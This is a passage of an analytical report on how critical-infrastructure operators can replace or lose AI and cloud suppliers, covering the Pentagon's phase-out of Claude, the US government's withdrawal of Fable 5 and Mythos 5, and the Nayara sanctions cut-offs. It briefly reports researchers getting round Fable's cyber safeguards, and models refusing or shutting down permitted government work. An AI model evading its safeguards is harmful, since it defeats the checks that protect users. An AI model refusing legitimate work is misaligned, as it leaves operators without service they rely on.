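Suppose the bank chooses a replacement for its fraud model on 1 March 2027. It needs nine months to validate the new model by running it beside the old one and comparing their decisions, including during the November sales, when customers' spending changes. The table shows three ways to time the switch.

| | Notice at once, no extension | Notice at once, customer extends | Notice after six months of testing |
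|---|---|---|---|
| Validation begins | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
| Bank gives notice | 1 March | 1 March | 1 September |
| Notice period ends | 1 May | 1 May | 1 November |
| Old service ends | 31 May | 1 December | 1 December |
| Validation ends | 1 December | 1 December | 1 December |
| Time without a validated model | 184 days | None | None |

Without an extension, the bank can exercise its exit right correctly and still spend six months without a validated model. It would have to start using the successor after only three months of testing or return to the fixed rules and accept more fraud. DORA would not excuse the gap, because it requires the bank to be able to leave without disrupting its business.

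The bank uses its extension to ask for a transition of seven months instead of 30 days. It should probably ask for longer, because it can extend only once. If tests in October show that the successor blocks too many honest customers, and the repair takes three months, the bank cannot demand more time under the Data Act. Two months' notice and the provider's seven-month extension would also add up to nine months, but that extension applies only if the transfer is technically unfeasible within 30 days. The provider could object that copying the bank's data takes only a week, however long the bank wants to test.

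Giving notice in September avoids the need for an extension, and the bank can delay its notice if the tests go badly. But the bank has to find and pay for the successor before telling the old provider, which may be difficult for a smaller operator.

All three timetables work only if the old model is safe to use until it is switched off. If the bank is leaving because the model has started to approve payments from stolen cards, keeping it for seven more months will not help. The bank would have to stop using the model's scores immediately and rely on its old filter, regardless of the transition terms in its contract.

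The timetable can also fail when the provider ends the service. A developer may retire a model with 60 days' notice. The bank could then request a switch, and the Data Act would require the provider to continue the services under the contract during the transition. But if that contract allows the provider to retire models, it is uncertain whether the bank could insist on the old version for another seven months. The bank would also lose its fraud scores, despite having a legal claim, if the provider went bankrupt and had nobody left to run the model, or if a government order forbade the provider to run it.

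### US federal purchasing rules

US federal law has no general equivalent of the Data Act's switching right, but the government sets terms for its own purchases. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, directs agencies to protect themselves against dependence on a single AI vendor. Their contracts should address knowledge transfer, data and model portability, licensing and transparent pricing. Because the memorandum covers model portability, an agency could get more than the Data Act gives a European bank, if the vendor agrees to hand over the model. However, the memorandum sets no standard notice or transition period, so an agency has to negotiate enough time to validate a successor.

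A July 2025 executive order on ideological bias in AI added a financial remedy for contracts involving large language models. If an agency terminates a contract because the vendor broke its terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the costs of decommissioning the model, which makes it easier for the agency to afford to leave.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published a draft standard clause for AI. The draft would give the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose and would bar the system from refusing work because of the provider's policies. A dispute over such policies preceded the removal of Claude from US military networks. The clause would make it harder for a provider to withhold its model from an agency, but a privately owned bank or power company would have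 to negotiate similar protection for itself.

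## The Pentagon's attempt to replace Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense spent about seven months removing Anthropic's Claude from its classified networks and installing other companies' models. This is the clearest recorded test of replacing an AI model that its operator depends on. President Trump ordered the change on 27 February and allowed six months for it. The department, which his administration calls the Department of War, was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic did not dispute that. The obstacles were the software, security approvals and working habits that had developed around the model.

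The United States counts the defence industrial base and government services among its critical infrastructure sectors, but a military network differs from a power grid. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at the research centre CSET, says Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Without it, analysts would have sorted intelligence more slowly. The delay could lead to deaths during a war, but it would not black out a city within seconds.

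### The dispute over two uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

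The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for the department's staff. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The department argued that no vendor may "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a lawful use, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026) in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Pentagon officials also thought the two exceptions left too many grey areas to be workable, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time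 to request an exception. If he is right, a commander might have had to wait for Anthropic's answer during an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues more generally that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when writing existing laws. He said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

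On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses against foreign adversaries, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat makes sense only if the department considered Claude hard to do without.

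### An immediate ban and a six-month phase-out

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave heavier users such as the Pentagon six months. Hegseth then ordered the supply chain designation, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and declared that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. A bank would secure this kind of transition help in its contract, whereas Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate.

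Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, which made the deadline 1 September. The designation took effect immediately, but Manson and Eastland's *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* reported that US forces were still using Claude in operations against Iran that week.

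Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking staff to identify what depended on Claude and what could replace it. The faster agencies had probably built less around the model than the Pentagon had.

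Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. It later had to amend the agreement, and Scientific American reports that the changes added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted. The department could therefore change suppliers, but doing so did not entirely end the argument over usage limits.

### Two courts, two results

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the first law was aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. Her rulings did not require the department to keep using Claude, so the phase-out could continue.

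The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 8 April it declined to pause the designation, citing the "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

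Part of the litigation concerned who could switch Claude off. Michael told the California court in March that Anthropic might alter the model or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could do neither. The copy on the department's systems does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then dropped its claim about deployed models and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

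The D.C. Circuit accepted the narrower argument. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

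A provider can influence what a model does without remote access by training it to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Such a refusal is a partial stop designed by the provider, and the operator may discover it only when it needs an answer. But testing can reveal many refusals in advance, and Lin noted that the department controlled when it deployed a new model.

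Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the full court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

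For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* notes.

### Where the dependence lay

Axios reported that Claude was still the only AI model available on the military's classified systems in February 2026, well into the dispute. The department therefore had no established substitute there when Trump gave the order. Michael said removing Claude was not like deleting Outlook from a desktop, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

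The best-known system using Claude was Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform from the software company Palantir that helps identify targets. People familiar with the matter told Manson and Eastland that Claude had become central to American operations against Iran and was one of several language models installed on Maven. Replacing Claude should be easier on a platform that already accepts more than one model than in software written for a single one.

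The department also used Claude for software development, analysis and internal automation. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reports that the model was often built into other systems, which made it hard to remove without disrupting the surrounding work. Claude turned large streams of data into readable intelligence. A successor needs access to the same data, and engineers have to check that it interprets the data correctly.

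Contractors also had a problem with products they had built with Claude's help. Code that Claude wrote keeps working after the model is removed, but the law firm Taft warned in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) that contractors might have to disclose or undo such work to avoid making false statements to the government. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do with this work.

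Any successor also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn says even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version of Claude on realistic tasks and compared its answers with human responses and earlier baselines. If a model comes from a new supplier, the supplier may need approval too. Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before it was cleared to support classified projects.

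Staff also had to adjust to the new model. People who had used Claude for months knew which requests it handled badly and which answers to check. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), expects a somewhat higher risk of it early in a changeover. Staff may keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Scientific American reported that the change was hardest on the heaviest users, who had the most customised workflows. A department could finish installing the new model months before these users knew how far to trust it.

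### Minutes, six months or eighteen months

Estimates of how long the replacement would take varied widely, largely because they covered different amounts of work.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Scientific American, which also quotes a source close to Palantir calling the swap simple | Installing a different model on a classified network |
| Six months, or 180 days | Trump and Hegseth; then the department's chief information officer | Removing Anthropic's products; this was a deadline and not a forecast |
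| Up to 18 months | Users inside the department, according to Capacity | Retraining tools, rebuilding connections to other software and revalidating the systems that relied on Claude |

The shortest estimate is plausible for what it covers. An engineer can load a new model quickly if the hardware is ready and the model is already approved. A source close to Palantir also had a reason to stress how simple the swap is, because the company benefits if customers believe its platform works with any model.

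Neither Trump nor Hegseth gave a technical reason for the six-month period when they announced it. A senior official had already told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain" to disentangle. Another said rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work, which would complicate an abrupt switch.

The users who gave the 18-month estimate knew what work would need rebuilding, but many staff liked Claude and may have preferred to keep it. Their figure was an upper limit and included revalidation, which can continue after the old model is gone. The department could therefore meet the six-month deadline and still have a year of repairs ahead.

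### What had moved by October

In early June, more than three months after the order, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September, nine days after the 180-day deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". The department therefore missed its deadline, though apparently not by much. In October it told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

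Michael did not explain what the 90 per cent measured, which could be programs, users or the volume of requests. The remaining tenth may have included the systems that were hardest to replace. He was also defending a decision he had helped to make. His figure is reasonable evidence that most of the classified work no longer ran on Claude, but it does not show that the replacements did the work equally well.

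Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. If so, the delay may have helped, because rival models that were slightly behind in February had another six months to improve. But he gave no test results, and speed matters little if the faster model makes more mistakes identifying targets.

An unnamed official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Much of that gap came from the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or work inside the official's inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence that the new models are worse than Claude.

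If the department's October statement was complete, none of its work still ran on Claude. Its position on Anthropic's newer models was less consistent. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos. The withdrawal of Mythos and another model, Fable, in June was a separate matter. In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials argued that the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos showed the downside of excluding Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

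### How far the experience applies to other operators

The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the successors, because Anthropic could not switch off the copies on classified systems. The phase-out therefore tested a planned replacement, not a sudden loss. If a water company sends requests to a model on the provider's servers, a dispute with the provider might stop the service before the company has found a successor.

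The department also had advantages that few operators share. The President had made the change a priority, and several of the world's largest AI companies wanted the business. A regional power company's preferred supplier may have no engineers free until next year.

General-purpose language models are also easier to replace than many industrial systems. Two models can summarise the same intelligence report, even if each needs different instructions. A controller trained on one city's pumps may have no ready-made substitute, and seven months would be a short time to find and test one. The Pentagon's experience is therefore a better guide for a bank that uses a language model to read documents, or a ministry that uses one to answer letters, than for a water utility.

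Contractors had to respond to a dispute they had no part in. Taft advised them to check for Claude in their own software and in other suppliers' products, then review their contracts and validate a replacement before the six months ended. A utility that works for the military could have to do the same even if its AI had never malfunctioned. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model to keep serving a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role.

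Michael himself called it a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. The department now plans to use several. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because, it said, no part of its work depended on a single language model supplier. It made that forecast in the first week and did not publish a test. A second supplier can help in an emergency only if the operator has already approved its model, connected it to the right data and trained staff to use it. On the classified networks, the Pentagon had to do much of this after deciding to remove Claude.

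## When a supplier or a government cuts off the service

An operator can lose access to an AI model within hours if somebody else runs it. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both from all customers that evening. Unlike the Pentagon, customers of a hosted model have no copy of their own to run instead.

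### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Both are built on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, including infrastructure companies, so they could find software weaknesses before attackers did.

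Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about it on Thursday night, as did at least five other companies. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called again at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes and did not describe the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

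The order, a letter from the Commerce Department, took effect immediately and required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone. The company had between four and five hours to comply, and its customers had only the rest of Friday evening after it notified them. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

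The legal basis was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the department had published three opinions since 2009 in which remote use of cloud software did not count as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators doubted it already had that power. Perez notes that an executive order on AI, signed ten days before the letter, did not give the department that authority either.

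Customers could do little about this that night. One of them, the Californian company Legion LegalTech, later sued the government because the order had cut off its software developers in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion makes software for lawyers, but the order would have cut off a power company's engineers abroad in the same way.

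### The dispute over the evidence

The government feared that hostile users could get past Fable's safeguards and use the model to break into computer systems. Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

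Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic chose the tests and had a strong interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

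The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. An official added that no other model had reached Mythos's level of capability. This difference in capability explains why the government singled out Anthropic, but not why a task that weaker models could perform made Fable dangerous.

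Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Because the restored product was slightly different, an operator that had tested Fable on its own software in June would have had to repeat some of those tests in July.

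### Who got the models back first

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". But *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was unclear which companies would be selected. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, when Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos for its remaining partners, including foreign ones. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

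The order of return suggests that officials knew the withdrawal was harming infrastructure operators. Nobody appears to have reported a power cut or a water shortage because of it, and the more likely harm was delay. A utility that used Mythos to search its control software for weaknesses would have found them two weeks later than it otherwise would, which gave attackers more time to find them first. A utility can usually tolerate that delay better than the loss of the system that runs its pumps.

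Some operators may have lost little. According to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, Anthropic had earlier given about 200 organisations a preview of Mythos, and some of them kept it throughout. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that security experts had already been telling teams that protect industrial equipment they did not need Mythos. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint thought such teams could use ordinary language models for report writing and other tedious work.

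The withdrawal was also a mild test because few companies could have built much around Fable in the three days it was available. The most exposed companies had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically, a risk that National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* singles out. A customer still using Opus 4.8 would have noticed nothing. The same order after three years would have left companies with far more to rebuild.

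### Nayara Energy, Microsoft and SAP

Suppliers can cut off office software in the same way. Nayara Energy runs an Indian refinery that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day, about 8 per cent of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in new sanctions over the war in Ukraine, and Microsoft then cut off its email, Teams messaging and other cloud services.

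Rediff (2025) dates the cut-off to Monday 28 July, while *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Ahead of Delhi High Court Hearing* (Particle.news) puts it around 22 July, so Nayara lost the services for either two days or about eight. Microsoft restored them at 10 am on 30 July, shortly before the Delhi High Court was due to hear Nayara's complaint. The court closed the case without deciding whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut off the services, but left Nayara free to return to court.

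Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to enforce European sanctions. But Microsoft has a large business in Europe, and a company in that position may choose to lose one Indian customer rather than risk breaking EU law. When Microsoft restored the services, a spokesperson said the company was still in talks with the EU about the continuity of service, according to Metro Vaartha's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing*.

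The refinery did reduce its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. The loss of Microsoft's services mainly affected office work. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions* explains that Nayara turned to a basic email service from the Indian company Rediff, which could not recover the messages and files held by Microsoft.

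While Nayara was seeking a court order, it complained that Microsoft had restricted access to its data and tools. But after Microsoft restored the services, Nayara announced "no disruption to business continuity", according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Both statements may be accurate if the refinery's control systems did not depend on Microsoft's cloud.

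In July 2025 a second supplier, the Indian arm of SAP, stopped supporting Nayara's installation of its software, which handles accounts, purchasing and stock. SAP left the software running, so the damage came slowly. Mint's *Delhi High Court directs SAP to restore software services to Nayara Energy* reports that Nayara could not install updates for changes to India's sales tax and lost the keys its programmers needed to modify SAP's code. The Indian arm argued that it had to follow EU sanctions because its parent company is German.

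On 21 September 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered SAP to restore Nayara Energy's support to what it had been before 24 July 2025. The contract had no sanctions clause, and switching software would have been slow and expensive, according to Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* (2026). The court considered the suspension illegal and a breach of contract, according to Jha's *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*. The order is interim, and it leaves SAP facing conflicting demands from an Indian court and European law. Although Nayara had a good legal claim, it went almost fourteen months without support.

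### Account suspensions and model retirement

Most interruptions have more ordinary causes than sanctions, such as an unpaid bill or a security threat. If an attacker steals a water company's password and uses its account to write malicious software, the provider has good reason to close the account at once, even though the company's pumps may depend on it. An operator can reduce this risk cheaply by keeping its control systems and office staff on separate accounts, as long as the contract does not let the provider suspend all the customer's accounts together.

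Scheduled retirement comes with more warning. The table compares the promised notice with what customers received in the two cases.

| Event | Notice to the customer | Time without the service |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 | A few hours at most | 19 days |
| Anthropic withdraws Mythos 5 | A few hours at most | 14 days for the first approved US organisations |
| Microsoft suspends Nayara's services | Little or none | 2 days, or about 8 |
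| SAP suspends Nayara's support | Little or none | Almost 14 months until the court's order |
| Anthropic retires a public model | At least 60 days | Permanent |
| OpenAI retires a generally available model | At least 6 months | Permanent |
| OpenAI retires a preview model | As little as 2 weeks | Permanent |

A sudden suspension and a planned retirement call for different preparations. For a suspension, the operator needs a fallback that starts immediately and can last for weeks, such as a night crew that can run the pumps by hand for three weeks. That crew is not enough when the supplier retires the model, because the loss is permanent. The operator then needs a successor it can validate before the notice period ends. A contract with a new provider that takes effect in two months can provide that successor, but it would not help during a sudden suspension.

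### A second supplier

The obvious protection is to buy a similar service from another supplier. The second system has to stay ready, so an operator may pay for it for years without needing it. The operator can reduce this waste by sending the second system a share of the routine work, which also shows whether it still functions.

A second service helps only if it can fail separately from the first. Fable was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as from Anthropic. A customer with contracts at all three clouds still had only one model, and Anthropic had to withdraw it everywhere. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5* cites a Reuters report that Amazon's cloud division confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions. After the model returned to Anthropic's own services, customers of those clouds still had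 to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there.

The opposite arrangement, two different models on one cloud, fails if the cloud does. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both will be unavailable at the same time for 0.01 per cent of the year, or less than an hour. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud they share, the operator will have neither for about 44 hours, so adding the second supplier only halves its downtime.

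Two suppliers can also be subject to the same government. Microsoft and SAP are based in different countries and sold Nayara different products, yet both withdrew within days of the same EU decision. On the day the first organisations regained access to Mythos, OpenAI limited its new model to a small group of partners at the US government's request. A European grid company with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI would still have only suppliers subject to the US government. It could add a European or Chinese supplier, but that supplier might be less capable or raise security concerns of its own.

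An older model from the same provider may be enough for a short interruption. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout June, and an operator that had already tested it could have switched in minutes. An older model would not help if the provider suspended the whole account.

### A model on the operator's own machines

An operator can avoid a remote cut-off by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The provider cannot withdraw that copy, and the model keeps working if the internet connection fails. Anthropic's test of the Amazon report is mildly encouraging for this approach, because Kimi K2.7 belongs to a series of models with published weights and could do the work that had alarmed the government. But the test was narrow, and Anthropic regards Mythos as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

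An operator that runs the model itself has to find machines and engineers and repair security flaws. A regional water company may find this too expensive if the model sits idle most of the year. A small model that only forecasts the next day's water demand could run on an ordinary computer, so the company might keep that function locally and accept losing the rest.

A local copy can also become outdated, much as SAP's software did at Nayara. It keeps running after the developer stops supporting it, but nobody outside the operating company fixes newly discovered faults. If the model turns out to be dangerous, no provider can recall it, so the operator has to notice the warning and act on it.

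### Notice clauses and remote access

A contract can require the provider to warn the customer before suspending service, pass on any government order immediately, and keep an older model available. It cannot guarantee sixty days' notice of a government order if the provider gets no advance notice itself. Nayara benefited because its contract with SAP had no clause about foreign sanctions. Suppliers who read the judgment will probably try to add one, and a small operator may have to accept it or pay more.

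Keeping copies of data costs less than most contractual protection. If Nayara had kept its messages and files somewhere Microsoft did not control, the replacement email service would have been much more useful. An operator would also benefit from keeping its own copies of the records it would need to test a successor system.

For equipment on its own site, the operator needs to control the provider's remote access. A provider that can log in to a pump controller to repair it can also disable it, deliberately or by mistake. The operator can keep that connection closed except during agreed work, and test updates before installing them. This slows support, and an urgent security repair may have to wait until someone at the waterworks is free to open the connection. Some providers may also refuse to guarantee a product they cannot reach.

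### Why providers and governments should keep this power

A provider can see misuse that no single customer can. If an attacker uses one model against fifty utilities, each may notice only a strange login, while the provider may see the whole campaign and be able to stop it. A rule that barred providers from suspending infrastructure customers would also protect an attacker who had taken over a utility's account.

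Governments may know of threats that they cannot disclose, and courts are slow. Nayara waited a year for its ruling on SAP, while a working technique for attacking power stations could spread in a day. Even opponents of the June order accept that governments need some power to block a model. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, under a transparent process set out in law. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the episode about as stupid as it could have been, but thinks the White House "absolutely needs" the ability to take such a model offline for a good reason, with some deference in an emergency.

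The case for sanctions is similar. The EU wanted to reduce Russia's income from oil, and sanctions lose much of their effect if suppliers may keep serving any company that calls itself essential. But the people who buy fuel from Nayara had no say in Rosneft's shareholding or the war, which is a reason to exempt services whose loss would mainly hurt the public.

The June order could have done less damage without giving up its purpose. The Commerce Department exempted trusted infrastructure organisations after two weeks, and it could have done so in the first letter if it had kept a list of them. Perez observes that the models were restored in stages and on the basis of evidence, which few legal provisions for stopping AI require. The drawback of a standing list is that the government would decide which companies deserved to keep working. One person familiar with the June order described it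 to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", and thought AI companies would now avoid crossing the White House.

Exempt operators would also become more attractive targets. If only a hundred or so organisations can use a powerful model, an attacker who wants access has to break into one of them, and a small water company's account is unlikely to be among the best defended.

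## Returning to manual operation: the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, but two months later they were still running their networks under constraints. Although the automation they lost was not AI and they had not chosen to switch it off, their experience shows what people need to take over a network without warning, as an operator might have to do if its AI suddenly became unavailable.

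### Several hours without power

The three companies carry electricity from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. Their dispatchers could open or close breakers, the large switches in a substation, from a control-room screen. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, describes how outsiders gained remote access to these controls and opened breakers. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other. The US government later attributed them to the Russian state.

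One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations from about 3:35 pm and reported that the disconnection lasted three hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, gives a total of at least 27 substations across all three companies. It describes that figure as too low, and Kyivoblenergo's count alone exceeds it.

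The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They locked dispatchers out of their workstations, erased computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. They disabled the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, a step E-ISAC and SANS call "blowing the bridges". Even a dispatcher with a working computer could no longer close the breakers remotely, so crews had to close them at the substations.

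The three companies restored power in hours, but all of them were still running under constraints when CISA published its alert on 25 February 2016, nine weeks after the attack.

Ukraine had to resort to manual operation again a year later. Slowik (2018) reports that an attack shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016 blacked out a substation belonging to Ukrenergo, the national transmission company. Staff switched to manual mode and began restoring power in 30 minutes. That was much faster than in 2015, but running one substation manually takes far fewer people than running 30 substations.

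### Breakers, dispatchers and crews

Three things made the return to manual control possible, starting with equipment that worked by hand. The attackers opened the breakers but did not wreck them, so a person in the substation could close them again. If only software could have operated the breakers, crews would have had to repair the communications equipment first.

The companies also had staff who understood the network. Before the attack, dispatchers decided which breakers to open and close, and the automation only carried out their commands. Afterwards, they could keep making those decisions and have crews at the substations carry them out instead of the remote link. At the water utility in the first section, the AI decides when to pump as well as sending the commands, so a crew taking over would first have to work out a pumping schedule.

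Finally, the utilities had enough people near the substations. E-ISAC and SANS note that distribution companies traditionally have branch offices for line crews, meter readers and local control staff. Neither investigation says how many people went to the substations, so other utilities cannot use the case to estimate how many they would need. The outage was also small by national standards, and E-ISAC and SANS rate its effect on Ukraine's power system as low. If the attackers had opened ten times as many breakers, the same crews might have needed days to restore power.

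The companies' automation had also made them attractive targets, because it let attackers open breakers at many substations remotely. A utility with less remote control would have been harder to black out this way. Further automation might also leave a utility with fewer staff to send to substations to operate the breakers by hand.

### Poland's unmanned substations

An attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 gives some evidence of how an attack affects a newer kind of grid. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, describes how attackers damaged control equipment at the substations of at least 30 wind and solar farms. Such substations are typically unmanned, and their owners manage them remotely. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely.

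The farms kept generating electricity because their turbines and panels did not need the remote link from minute to minute. This gave the owners time to repair the link, which mattered because snowstorms in Poland that week might have slowed crews travelling to the 30 scattered sites. CERT Polska found that the attackers could also have disrupted generation, but that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the national grid.

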